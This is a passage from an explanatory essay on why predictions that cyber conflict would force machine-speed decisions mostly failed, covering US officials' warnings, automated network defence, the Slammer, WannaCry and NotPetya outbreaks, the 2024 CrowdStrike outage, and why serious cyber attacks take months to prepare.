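# Why predictions that cyber conflict would force machine-speed decisions mostly failed

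## What officials predicted about speed in cyber conflict

In cyber conflict, states or groups working for them use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage one another's machines. Most of it is espionage, in which an intruder copies information and tries to leave no trace. A smaller part consists of effects operations, which aim to disrupt or destroy, for example by wiping disks or cutting off electricity. The US military's definition of cyberspace, given in *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), covers the processors inside other equipment as well as the internet and telecommunications, so an operation in cyberspace can have physical results.

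From about 2010, American officials warned that cyber conflict would move too fast for people to manage. Attacks had flooded government websites with traffic in Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. Also in 2008, a foreign intelligence service had used an infected flash drive to get malicious code onto classified Pentagon networks. In May 2010 the Pentagon activated a new headquarters, US Cyber Command, under General Keith Alexander, who also ran the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. The command inherited rules of engagement from 2004, and many of the warnings date from the two years when officials and members of Congress argued over what should replace them. In that debate, officials could talk about milliseconds to describe the technology, to make a forecast or to request authority, and sometimes to do all three at once.

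### Levels, loops and the decision window

Military planners sort decisions into three levels. The tactical level concerns a single engagement, such as whether to block one suspicious connection. The operational level concerns a campaign, such as which networks to break into over the coming year and in what order. At the strategic level, political leaders decide which goals to pursue and which risks to accept, including whether to retaliate. Software may make a tactical decision in a fraction of a second during a campaign that lasts months, so a claim about "the speed of cyber" is hard to interpret without knowing which level the speaker means.

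Officials also often refer to loops. The "OODA loop" is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the usual advice is to complete it faster than the opponent. A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each action, and *on the loop* when a person watches and can stop an action already under way. Under *pre-authorisation*, a person decides in advance which actions a machine or a subordinate may take, and within what limits. *Machine speed* is a pace set by computers, too fast to consult a person on each step.

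The decision window is the time left for a person to choose:

> decision window = time until serious harm − time to detect the threat − time to carry out a response

Detection includes attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, whenever the response needs a target.

*Cybercom chief*, Roulo's Pentagon news report on a 2012 talk, quoted Alexander's figure of about 134 milliseconds for a piece of information to circle the globe. At that speed, an attack from the far side of the world would arrive in 67 milliseconds. If it did serious harm on arrival, and a sensor along the route needed 20 milliseconds to detect it and a filter needed 5 to drop it, 67 − 20 − 5 = 42 milliseconds would remain for a decision. People need roughly 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on, so nobody could approve the block in time, and a supervisor on the loop would see only the result.

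Suppose the code got through and the government must decide whether to retaliate. Its analysts expect another serious attack in 120 days, investigators need 60 days to name the culprit, and the military needs 14 days to prepare a reply. That leaves 120 − 60 − 14 = 46 days to decide. If the investigation took 110 days instead, the result would be minus 4 days, and leaders could not fix this by deciding faster. They would need a faster investigation, a reply prepared in advance, or a way to withstand the second attack. All these figures are illustrative except Alexander's 134 milliseconds and the human reaction time.

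So one attack can leave 42 milliseconds for one decision and 46 days for another. Much of the argument about speed comes from people applying the 42-millisecond limit to the decision that has 46 days.

A buffer is anything that gives decision-makers more time or reduces the harm of responding late. If a utility can restore power by hand within an hour, for instance, a late response does less damage. Institutional buffers come from rules or organisations. Requiring a general to get the president's approval before damaging a foreign network slows the attack and so gives the other side more time, but the president could quickly abolish that requirement, and might do so under pressure. Circumstantial buffers come from technology or the stakes, such as the months an intruder needs to break into a hardened network and learn how it works. No order can abolish that delay, but better tools might shorten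 it. Circumstantial buffers fail when the technology or the stakes change, whether or not anybody wanted it.

### Four predictions

The warnings of these years contain at least four separate claims, and each needs its own test.

| Prediction | What would bear it out | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated defence | Software blocks intrusions with no person approving each block | Analysts go on approving blocks one at a time |
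| Delegated retaliation | Software or junior commanders may strike back on their own authority | Presidents and ministers keep that approval for themselves |
| Minutes for leaders | Leaders must choose a response within minutes or suffer badly for the delay | Leaders take days or months at tolerable cost |
| Runaway exchange | Attack and reply follow each other faster than either government can halt them | Exchanges stop, or pause long enough for someone to choose |

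**Automated defence** had the widest support, partly because the equipment was already running. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, gave the standard account in his *Foreign Affairs* article *Defending a New Domain* (2010). He wrote that "milliseconds can make a difference," so the military had to respond to attacks as they happened or even before they arrived. The NSA had built scanners for the points where military networks meet the open internet, which used intelligence warnings to stop malicious code in real time. Lynn called them "part sensor, part sentry, part sharpshooter" and reported that they already protected every defence and intelligence network in the .mil domain.

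Lynn also argued that if the defences had to act that fast, the rules of engagement for network defence "must be set largely in advance", which amounts to pre-authorisation. He did not claim this would be easy, since the rules would have to distinguish between a bored hacker, a thief, a spy and an enemy attacking the country. In October 2010 he was still saying that nobody had an agreed definition of a cyber attack, according to Pellerin, in *Cyberspace is the new domain of warfare*. A filter can drop a piece of code without such a definition, but it is much harder to see how anyone could write an automatic rule for striking back without one.

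In his first public speech as head of Cyber Command, *U.S. Cybersecurity Policy and the Role of U.S. CYBERCOM*, Alexander (2010) also said that the military had to operate at "net speed" through "automated, autonomous decision-making". Two years later he wanted companies that run critical infrastructure to report attacks "at network speed", and *NSA chief discusses challenges, opportunities of cyberworld* (Garamone, 2012) paraphrased him as saying that human reactions were too slow. *At a Cyber Crossroads*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoted the Air Force's chief scientist, Mark Maybury, describing decisions where "we're talking 15 milliseconds".

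Michael Donley, the secretary of the Air Force, was more careful than people who quote him tend to suggest. In the prepared text of his March 2012 speech, *Remarks of the Honorable Michael B. Donley* (2012), he describes the OODA loop as running at network speed "in some cases" and credits the observation to Alexander. Bejtlich (2014) quoted the line without the qualifier in *Strategy, Not Speed*, an essay critical of this emphasis on speed. With the qualifier, Donley's claim is modest and surely true, since the Slammer worm had spread faster than people could respond as early as 2003.

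Later technical papers took the point as a premise. Booker and Musman (2020) wrote in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* that attacks can run far too fast for a human in the loop, and sometimes too fast for one on the loop. Both worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government. They proposed an automated defender that plans several moves ahead under uncertainty, and illustrated it on a model network of four machines. At each step, the defender could reset a single machine, reset everything or do nothing.

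Those numbers determine how readily the software acts. Ignoring later points, a full reset is worth the 50-point penalty only if it removes more than a one-in-sixteen chance of losing 800 points, because 50/800 = 0.0625. A larger penalty for resets raises the level of suspicion at which the software acts. People set these penalties, so the system still depends on human judgement, but they exercise it before anyone knows what the attack will look like.

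The model supports automation because planning is hard when sensors can err, which has little to do with speed. Even on this small network, some of the best plans branched into more than 100,000 nodes once the sensors were fallible. In the example that Booker and Musman drew out in full, the attacker is slow, doing nothing at any given step with probability 0.9, and the difficulty is that a run of false alarms may hide a real intrusion. The result is decent evidence that a hurried analyst would choose badly, but Booker and Musman assumed how fast real attacks run. The Australian defence scientists Salmond and colleagues also offered a diagnosis without measurements. They listed "extreme velocity" as only one of the reasons commanders lose control in cyberspace, along with its variety and the ease with which people can alter it.

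**Delegated retaliation** had far less support. Alexander came closest to supporting it. In the 2010 speech he wanted command of both defensive and offensive capabilities to run at net speed, although he also said that full-spectrum operations would take place under the authority of the president and the secretary of defense. In March 2012 he told senators he hoped the new rules would "maximize pre-authorization of defense responses and empower activity at the lowest level", according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012).

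Alexander gave the example of an adversary that Cyber Command had watched trying to take about 3 gigabytes of data from a defence contractor. The command's staff had to contact the company person to person while the theft was going on, which he compared to sending a letter by ordinary mail in the age of networks. He wanted authority to stop such a theft while it was happening, but the president and the secretary would decide on anything beyond that. "These are not options that we would take," he said; the command would propose them and the administration would choose.

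Other officials also asked for delegated defence but expected senior leaders to keep control of retaliation. Leon Panetta, the secretary of defense, said in October 2012 that the country needed the option to act against an imminent and destructive attack "when directed by the president", as Nextgov's *Panetta, Alexander stress urgency of cyberdefense* (2012) reported. The boundary between defence and retaliation is not always clear. Stopping a theft in progress may require interfering with a computer abroad, and Lynn had pointed out that attackers often work through hijacked servers in neutral countries, where a response could have unintended consequences. A junior officer pre-authorised to defend a network could in principle do something that a foreign government regards as an attack.

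The prediction that leaders would have only minutes to decide had the most memorable phrases and the weakest reasoning. In his 2012 talk at the Aspen Institute, Alexander argued that deterrence had worked for nuclear weapons partly because decision times were much slower than they are for cyber threats. He said that information circles the globe in 134 milliseconds and that "your decision space in cyber" is half that, which Roulo printed as "60 seconds". Half of 134 milliseconds is 67 milliseconds, so the printed unit is probably a slip. The larger problem is that Alexander compared the time information takes to travel, which does affect whether a filter can catch a piece of code, with the time a president would have had to answer a nuclear launch.

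Bejtlich credited the phrase "lightning speed" to Alexander, but the official record of the hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (2012), attributes it to Representative Michael Conaway of Texas. Conaway said that a cyber attack "is over before you know what happened," whereas even a Soviet missile launch would have come with some warning. He was arguing against dividing cyber defence between the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. When he asked whether the new rules would be quick enough to stop an attack, Alexander replied that he was "pushing for" rules that would let his forces prevent one. The Washington Times (2012) also attributed that day's worry about speed to lawmakers. Mac Thornberry, who chaired the session, asked about Congress's power to declare war, "how can you do that at the speed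 of light". A week later Senator John McCain spoke of threats that materialise in milliseconds.

Two Pentagon officials had meanwhile given reasons to doubt the conclusion. In *Remarks on Cyber at the Council on Foreign Relations*, Lynn (2010) said that a keystroke travels twice around the world in 300 milliseconds, but that the forensic work to identify an attacker may take months. He concluded that threats of retaliation would deter poorly and that the country needed defences good enough to deny an attacker any benefit. He did not conclude that presidents would have only minutes to choose a response, and he could hardly have done so, since for months they might not know whom to hit.

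The other was Madelyn Creedon, an assistant secretary of defense, who told the House Armed Services Committee that after an attack the president would still have the full range of options, including diplomacy and conventional force. Her remark points to a weakness in the comparison with nuclear war. A president facing incoming missiles had to hurry because they might destroy the weapons needed for a reply or kill the people with authority to order it. A cyber attack that shuts down a power grid leaves the bombers intact. A victim that doesn't act in the first minutes loses a chance to prevent damage, which is serious, but can still respond later. Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation had already argued for waiting. The nuclear comparison would be sound again if a cyber attack could blind a country's command systems just before a conventional assault.

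Predictions of a **runaway exchange**, a chain of automatic attack and counter-attack, came mainly from outside government. None of the officials above forecast one, though someone who combined their remarks could easily imagine it. Scholars of a possible crisis between the United States and China came nearer to forecasting one. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) summarised several ways earlier scholars thought cyber capabilities could make such a crisis harder to control. Leaders might feel pressure to use force before an attacker degraded their military networks. They might mistake espionage for preparations to attack, since the two look alike from inside a network. Operators might damage an opponent's systems by accident, or a government might blame its rival for a third party's work.

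Of the routes to escalation, only the pressure to move first depends on a short decision window. The others involve misunderstanding, which extra time would usually help investigators correct. An exchange can therefore escalate slowly if everyone deliberates at length but relies on a false belief. Evidence that cyber conflict proceeds at a human pace is evidence against a fast spiral, but not against a slow one.

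Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and Robert Knake wrote *Cyber War* (2010) for a general audience. They defined cyberwar as a state's penetration of another nation's computers to cause damage or disruption. They worried about how near-instant attacks would affect leaders in a crisis, but their main contribution was the claim that cyberwar could "change the world military balance", which Physics Today's *Are we unprepared to fight a cyberwar?* (2010) relayed from a review in *Slate*. If a cyber attack could do as much harm as a major war, responding too late would be catastrophic, and a demand for fast decisions would follow more naturally. However, a favourable *Book Review* (2013) noted that several of the book's cases were espionage, not war.

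None of these people made all four predictions. Lynn expected automated defence under rules written beforehand, but he also expected forensic work to take months, which is hard to reconcile with a president having only minutes to decide. Alexander accepted automated defence, wanted pre-authorised countermeasures and, at Aspen at least, believed that decision time had collapsed, but he did not ask to retaliate on his own authority. Donley predicted a fast decision loop only in some cases. The lawmakers worried about warning and about who would be in charge, and only the academics predicted the spiral.

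### Early dissent

Critics questioned the warnings almost as soon as they appeared. In April 2010, Harper's Cato Institute note *Fact-Checking "Cyberwar"* (2010) drew attention to a hostile review of Clarke and Knake by Ryan Singel, a longtime computer security reporter at *Wired*. That dispute was about whether the threat was real. Richard Bejtlich, a former Air Force intelligence officer who was by then chief security strategist at the security company FireEye, made the fuller argument about speed in 2014.

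Bejtlich granted that computers had changed greatly. A 2012 iPhone had a processor more than 270 times faster than that of the first IBM personal computer. But he argued that the people breaking into computers still worked at human speed. He also thought that most security professionals focused on tools and gave little thought to the goals and strategy of their own defence. He based his argument on old intrusions.

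In 1986 Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who also helped run the computers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, traced a 75-cent accounting error to an intruder. He left the intruder's access open, tapped the lines through which remote users connected, set up a crude alarm, and watched the man try to enter about 450 other computers in search of secrets for Soviet intelligence. Only five of the target sites noticed and got in touch. In August 1992, staff at Texas A&M University found intruders on a campus with some 12,000 Unix machines and chose to monitor a compromised workstation before securing it. They had at first taken the intruders for amateurs, but the monitoring revealed a more skilled group behind the amateurs, one that their initial response could not have handled. If they had cut the connection at once, the skilled group might have kept its access without their knowing.

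Bejtlich also drew on Jason Healey's 2013 history of cyber conflict. Healey wrote that a tactical engagement can happen as quickly as someone presses the Enter key, but that conflicts are usually campaigns of "weeks, months, or years". This is good evidence against the idea that leaders have only minutes to decide, but not against automated defence, which operates at the tactical level.

The historical cases are also limited as evidence, because Stoll and the Texas team were watching intruders who wanted to stay. A spy gains from staying inside a network longer, so a patient defender can learn from him while suffering only moderate harm. An attacker who plans to wipe the disks may also spend months getting in, but once he gives the command, the damage from waiting grows very quickly. Bejtlich also cared more about speed than his title implies. He recommended rapid detection, response and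 containment, and objected mainly to the belief that speed alone could replace a plan.

### Who gained from the language of speed

Some officials cited speed when discussing organization, funding and procurement. Alexander told his 2010 audience that Cyber Command depended on "net-speed intelligence", so it was "not only wise, but an imperative" to house the command with the NSA, which he also led. Donley moved directly from the OODA loop to the Air Force's request for $4.0 billion for "cyberspace superiority". Lynn wanted faster procurement, and contrasted the Pentagon's average of 81 months to field a new computer system with the 24 months Apple had needed for the iPhone. Conaway and McCain cited speed in arguing against giving the Department of Homeland Security the leading role.

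At a time of cuts, McCain told the Senate Armed Services Committee that cyber was one of the only growing areas of the defence budget, with nearly $3.4 billion for cybersecurity in the 2013 request. (The Air Force's larger figure evidently includes items that the department-wide figure leaves out, such as communications upgrades.) Cyber Command's share was only $182 million. According to *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012), it had an authorised staff of 937, and the supporting commands of the armed services had more than 12,000 people.

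The inference that officials stressed speed to win money or authority does not fit the record very well. Alexander told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he was seeking no legal powers beyond those in the bills then before Congress. When McCain invited him to claim the whole mission for Cyber Command, Alexander defended Homeland Security's role inside the country. Donley warned his audience that cyber forces might not bring the rapid growth in manpower and budgets that some of them expected.

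It seems safer to infer only that the new command, which had to explain itself to Congress, had found an argument anyone could grasp at once and had little reason to keep specifying which decisions had to be made in milliseconds. The sceptics had interests of their own. FireEye sold products for detecting intruders, so Bejtlich's advice to watch the network closely would have helped its business whether or not he was right about speed.

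## What was handed to machines: detection, blocking and patching

The prediction that defence would be automated largely came true, and part of it was already true when it was made. The NSA's scanners were already dropping malicious code when Lynn described them in 2010. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, wrote in his September 2026 essay *Machine Speed is a lie* that an empty web server listening on the usual ports would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. People could not approve each block individually at that volume, but they kept more control over later steps, such as shutting down a network or resetting everyone's passwords.

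### How an automated defence works

Hutchins's main example is the theft of passwords from a Windows computer. When a technician logs on to an employee's laptop remotely, Windows may keep a hash of the technician's password, a scrambled version of it, in the memory of a process named lsass.exe. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so an intruder who copies it can log on elsewhere as the technician. An automated defence against this runs in five steps:

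1. A sensor, which is a program on the laptop, records that some other program is reading the memory of lsass.exe.
2. A rule compares that event with descriptions of known attacks. Ordinary office software almost never reads this memory, so a match is strong evidence. Where no single event is so telling, a statistical model can add up several weak signals.
3. If the evidence passes a threshold, the software acts. It cuts the laptop off from the office network and the internet, and it locks the technician's account.
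4. The software writes a log of what it saw and did.
5. An analyst reads the log, then either reconnects the laptop or starts looking for other machines that the intruder may have reached.

The analyst comes last, but other people have already pre-authorised the action by choosing the rule, the threshold and the machines it covers.

Companies can let software isolate a laptop because a false alarm does little harm. At worst, one employee can't work until a technician reconnects the machine. "You can always reconnect an endpoint," Hutchins wrote, but "you can't un-ransom a network." Suppose a needless isolation wastes $200 of someone's time and a ransom attack on the whole network costs $2 million. Isolating the laptop is then worthwhile if the chance that it prevents such an attack is greater than one in 10,000. Isolating the server that holds a hospital's patient records is riskier, because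 it could delay treatment, and reconnecting the server an hour later would not undo the delay.

Retaliation fails both tests, which is why reports of an NSA programme called MonsterMind caused alarm. James Bamford disclosed it in *Wired* in August 2014, after interviewing Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked the agency's documents. According to the passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), MonsterMind would look for traffic patterns typical of a foreign attack and block the attack at the point of entry. Bamford wrote that similar programmes had existed for decades, but that MonsterMind was new because it "would automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

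Little else is public. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, a report from the news agency AFP, described the tool as still in development, and the NSA declined to comment. Neither account specifies whether firing back would have meant breaking a connection or damaging the computer at the other end, an important difference. They also don't establish that the NSA ever switched the tool on.

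Like Lynn, Snowden worried about attacks routed through neutral countries. He added that someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also said the software would have to intercept nearly all private traffic entering the United States to find the attacks. A filter's owner can remove a mistaken block, but can't repair the harm if the filter wrongly damages a foreign hospital's computer, and may not even learn of it. MonsterMind is decent evidence that people inside the NSA considered letting software retaliate on its own, but not that any president authorized it.

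### Three fast outbreaks

The strongest evidence for automated defence comes from worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Slammer, released in January 2003, attacked computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database. Earlier worms had to open a connection and wait for an answer before sending a copy. Slammer fitted into a single packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its network link allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports up to 26,000 infection attempts a second from one machine.

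The same team's first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at the start. At that rate, one infection would become 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. The outbreak slowed once its own traffic clogged the networks, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Cash machines failed, airlines cancelled flights, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals, although the worm carried no code intended to do damage.

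Network operators reacted quickly by human standards, and within an hour many had blocked all traffic to port 1434, the numbered channel that Slammer used. Moore and colleagues found that the blocks freed up bandwidth but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. They concluded that defences against worms had to be automatic. They also explained that this block was an easy choice because hardly any important service used port 1434. If Slammer had used the port for ordinary web traffic, a blanket block might have done more harm than the worm, and applying one automatically would have made things worse.

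John Kristoff, then a network operator at a Chicago university, described those choices in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023). Some large carriers argued that their job was to deliver packets, not to act as a firewall, but many of them applied temporary filters anyway. A good number of the filters were still in place twenty years later, perhaps because nobody had the job of removing them. By then, Kristoff could find no trace of the worm on about 300 monitoring systems.

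Kristoff's own answer was a standing limit that let each 100-megabit connection on his campus send out only 10 megabits per second of the kind of traffic Slammer used. Normal programs never needed more, so the limit had almost no effect on an ordinary day. It would slow a similar worm from the start, without anyone having to recognise it.

WannaCry spread between Windows computers in May 2017 and encrypted their files for ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the effects on England's National Health Service, put the number of infected computers at more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped the encryption without realising it.

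The day after WannaCry struck, Hutchins described his response in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). The campaign began at about nine in the morning, British time. Hutchins got back from lunch at about 2:30, obtained a copy of the malware and saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to count infected machines, as he had registered several thousand others over the previous year. But WannaCry shut itself down whenever that address answered. At about half past six, a colleague told him that the registration had caused the encryption. Hutchins then ran the malware with the address working and again with it blocked, and found that the registration had prevented the encryption.

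So a person did intervene usefully in a machine-speed outbreak, but more than five hours after it started and partly by luck. Hutchins's action then automatically protected the files on every newly infected machine that could reach the address. He thought at the time that he had also stopped the worm from spreading, but in 2026 he wrote that it still circulates, without the ransomware.

NHS managers meanwhile had to decide whether to disconnect. Of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, at least 80 were disrupted, and 46 of those were not counted as infected. Some of these 46 had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, because central advice had not arrived in time. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and took over coordination at 6:45 pm. The shutdowns may well have protected some trusts, but staff had to work with pen and paper,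 and national bodies struggled to reach trusts that had turned off their email. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost across the service.

A month later, NotPetya left people even less time to respond. According to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), Russian military hackers took over the update servers of a Ukrainian accounting program in the spring and used them in June to release a worm that made computers permanently unusable. The worm combined a leaked NSA tool for breaking into unpatched machines with a program that took passwords from memory, so it could also enter patched ones. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)* places 80% of the affected systems in Ukraine. The worm brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and infected part of a transit hub in 16 seconds.

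An office of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, used the Ukrainian program. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, told Computer Weekly that the worm infected 55,000 client machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, when it "ran out of things to infect". Staff ran through the corridors shouting at colleagues to unplug their computers, and needed more than two hours to disconnect the global network. Even if they had recognised the attack instantly, the decision window would have been 7 − 0 − 120 = −113 minutes. They actually took several hours to establish the cause, Banks said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*.

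People were left to make decisions about damage and recovery. Oleh Derevianko, who founded a Ukrainian security company, spent the day advising executives to unplug their networks even if that meant closing the business, but often they had already waited too long. Maersk sent most of its office staff home. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* quoted Maersk's chairman as saying that the company worked by hand for ten days while it installed 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

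Microsoft had published the relevant patch before each of these outbreaks, six months before in Slammer's case. In March and April 2017, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent urgent warnings to patch. The patch alone would not have kept out NotPetya, but it would have kept out the other two, and administrators had weeks or months to install it.

### Minutes to contain an intruder

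Worms this fast are unusual. In most serious criminal intrusions, software may find the way in, but a person directs the rest of the break-in. The security industry measures that person's pace by breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It described the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year.

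CrowdStrike sells products for catching intruders quickly and attributed the faster attacks to AI in its press release, so it has an interest in both the numbers and the explanation. The figures cover only criminals, so they don't measure how fast states run their campaigns. Still, Hutchins, who distrusts the industry's marketing more than most, accepts that attackers are getting faster and bases his own argument on these numbers.

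Hutchins disputes the claims that AI has suddenly brought attacks to machine speed and that only AI can stop them. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. Large language models are also slower than ordinary code, and he estimates that WannaCry could infect hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Average breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He thinks criminals could have automated the manual part of most intrusions with a simple script, but didn't because their attacks were already succeeding without it.

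His more important point concerns what happens after an alert. In a typical company, an analyst first checks that the alert is real and declares an incident. Other departments then discuss what to do, and only after that does anyone remove the intruder and change the stolen passwords. The whole process can take days. Suppose AI cut detection and checking to zero but the removal still took 30 minutes. Against an average intruder, the decision window would be 29 − 0 − 30 = −1 minute. (An intruder who reaches a second machine has not yet taken over the network, so missing this deadline is bad but not always fatal.)

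Hutchins therefore puts prevention first. Windows can keep password hashes in a protected area that an intruder can't read, and administrators can give each machine a different local password and stop office computers from connecting directly to each other. These measures work however fast an attacker moves. He also wants automatic isolation for unmistakable signs of attack, which most security products already include. He thus supports automated defence, provided it relies on simple and predictable rules.

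Others want software to exercise more judgement. In *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, Sinkewicz (2026) reported that Yagub Rahimov, an AI security specialist, thought coordinated swarms of AI agents might be too fast for human-led defences, though he saw no reason to panic.

The best case for autonomous defence starts from Hutchins's own arithmetic. If companies lose because they wait for a meeting before removing an intruder, they could let software do that too. Fixed rules can handle blatant acts such as reading lsass.exe, but an intruder who logs on with a stolen password looks much like an employee. Somebody has to weigh several weak signals before locking that account, and a person may not have time if attackers automate their side. Prevention is better, but organisations often neglect it for years. NHS Digital had inspected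 the security of 88 trusts before WannaCry, and none had passed.

Hutchins replies that an AI defender has a harder job than an AI attacker. The attacker usually learns at once whether a step has worked, whereas the defender has to sort through far more data while avoiding false alarms and keeping services running. He adds that AI-run attacks are still too rare for anyone to know whether AI defenders would beat them. His evidence that they are rare is partly his own view of criminal operations, which outsiders can't check. The lack of tests doesn't show that AI defenders would fail, but it is a good reason not to let them make changes that are hard to undo. People who think AI is accelerating attacks may also favor a remedy similar to his. Steve Wallin of IBM says in *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026) that the speed of AI-assisted attacks made prevention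 and recovery more urgent.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders who repair a flaw before an attacker uses it don't have to race the intruder. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two contests to find out how much of that work machines can do. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computer systems competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them in its rivals' copies and patch its own. Systems lost points for patches that slowed a program down or broke it. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human hackers and came last.

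In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, competing systems combined language models with older methods of analysis to find and patch flaws that the organisers had inserted into real open-source software. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 of the inserted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and supplied 11 patches for them. The volunteers and companies that maintain the software still had to decide whether to accept the patches.

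### When the fix does the damage

Fast defensive changes can themselves cause outages. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its security software on Windows computers around the world. The company distributed such rules often and quickly so that customers could recognise the latest attack methods. According to CrowdStrike's later analysis, the new rules referred to 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. The company's automatic checks had missed the mismatch.

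CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost service. Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to restart many of the computers by hand and delete the file. The change had looked reversible because CrowdStrike could always send another update, but computers that kept crashing could not receive one.

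The update was also unbounded, since it went to all eligible machines at nearly the same time. People at CrowdStrike had chosen this in advance. Customers could delay new versions of the main program, but not these rule updates. Afterwards the company promised to release rules in stages and let customers control when they arrived. A staged release leaves some machines without the newest protection for longer, but a faulty update reaches only the first group. Administrators face a similar choice with patches. If they test a patch for a day, attackers have another day to use the flaw, but if they install it untested, they may cause an outage.

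## Why serious attacks take months to prepare, and whether AI changes that

NotPetya disabled Maersk's computers in seven minutes, but its makers had spent about six months preparing it. Attacks on a single well-protected target usually take longer to prepare. This delay results from circumstances rather than from any rule or institution. It limits how soon a state can launch a serious attack after deciding to, and it gives defenders a chance to notice the intruder.

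### Why intruders keep returning to reconnaissance

Military training often depicts an intrusion as a ladder, in which attackers study the target, find a flaw, write code to exploit it, get in, secure their access and finally cause the damage. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Aybars Tuncdogan, who teaches information security at King's College London, explained that planners who take the ladder literally misjudge the timing, because operators go back and forth between the steps and some steps take far longer than others. Just studying the target can take years.

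Tuncdogan's example is an imaginary munitions factory whose output an enemy wants to reduce. The office computers connect to the internet, but the production machinery runs on separate networks, and the weapon designs are kept on a few machines with no outside connection (an "air gap"). From outside, the attacking team can form only a rough picture of the factory's suppliers, staff and equipment. If it breaks into the email system, it may control only one account, which can only send and receive messages. Through that account, the team can see parts of the factory that it could not see before, so it begins reconnaissance again. The next flaw it needs may not exist until the factory installs a new component, so the team may have to wait. If a defender notices something odd and takes a server offline, the team may lose much of its progress.

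If the attackers simply crash the machinery once they reach it, the engineers will investigate and close off the route. To hold production down for months, the attackers have to learn how the plant normally runs and interfere without giving themselves away.

Repeated attempts can stretch preparation past a year. Suppose the factory has three internal barriers, each attempt on a barrier takes eight weeks, and one attempt in three succeeds. The team will need three attempts per barrier on average, or nine in all. That takes 72 weeks, although the command that stops the machinery may take only a second to send.

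These numbers are invented, but the total agrees with a rule of thumb from Jack Watling, a specialist in land warfare. In *Spare Me Your Cyber-Age Technobabble*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, he wrote that successful campaigns against advanced networks usually take a year or two and that most attacks fail. He added that attackers can't reliably choose when to strike. Code often crosses an air gap only when an insider makes a mistake, and a routine patch may remove the flaw before the attacker gives the order.

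### Speed, intensity and control

The fullest theory of the delay comes from Lennart Maschmeyer, then a researcher at ETH Zürich, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He treats hacking as a form of subversion, like planting a spy in a factory. Attackers turn the victim's own systems against the victim. This takes few resources, but they have to work through systems that somebody else designed and that they never fully understand. They also have to stay hidden until the effect occurs, because a victim who finds them can delete their code and repair the flaw, whereas an air force can go on bombing after the enemy has seen it.

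Maschmeyer derives limits on three things from this. *Speed* is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. *Intensity* combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. *Control* covers both the attacker's hold on the system and the ability to produce only the intended effect.

Maschmeyer argues that a gain in speed, damage or control tends to reduce the other two. A hurried attacker has less time for reconnaissance, so he makes more mistakes and can do less. A more damaging attack requires deeper or wider access, which takes time to build and gives the victim more chances to discover it. A more controlled attack requires more study, or fewer and less sensitive targets. In his view, an attacker can maximise at most two of the three. He describes this as a tendency, all else being equal, and allows for rare exceptions when hackers are both exceptionally skilled and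 exceptionally lucky.

He tested the theory on five disruptive operations against Ukraine, using forensic reports and interviews with 23 people. He attributes four of the operations to Sandworm, a hacking group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Ukraine was a hard test for his theory because preparation there should have been unusually easy. Russian hackers knew the language, many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology, and Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions.

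| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
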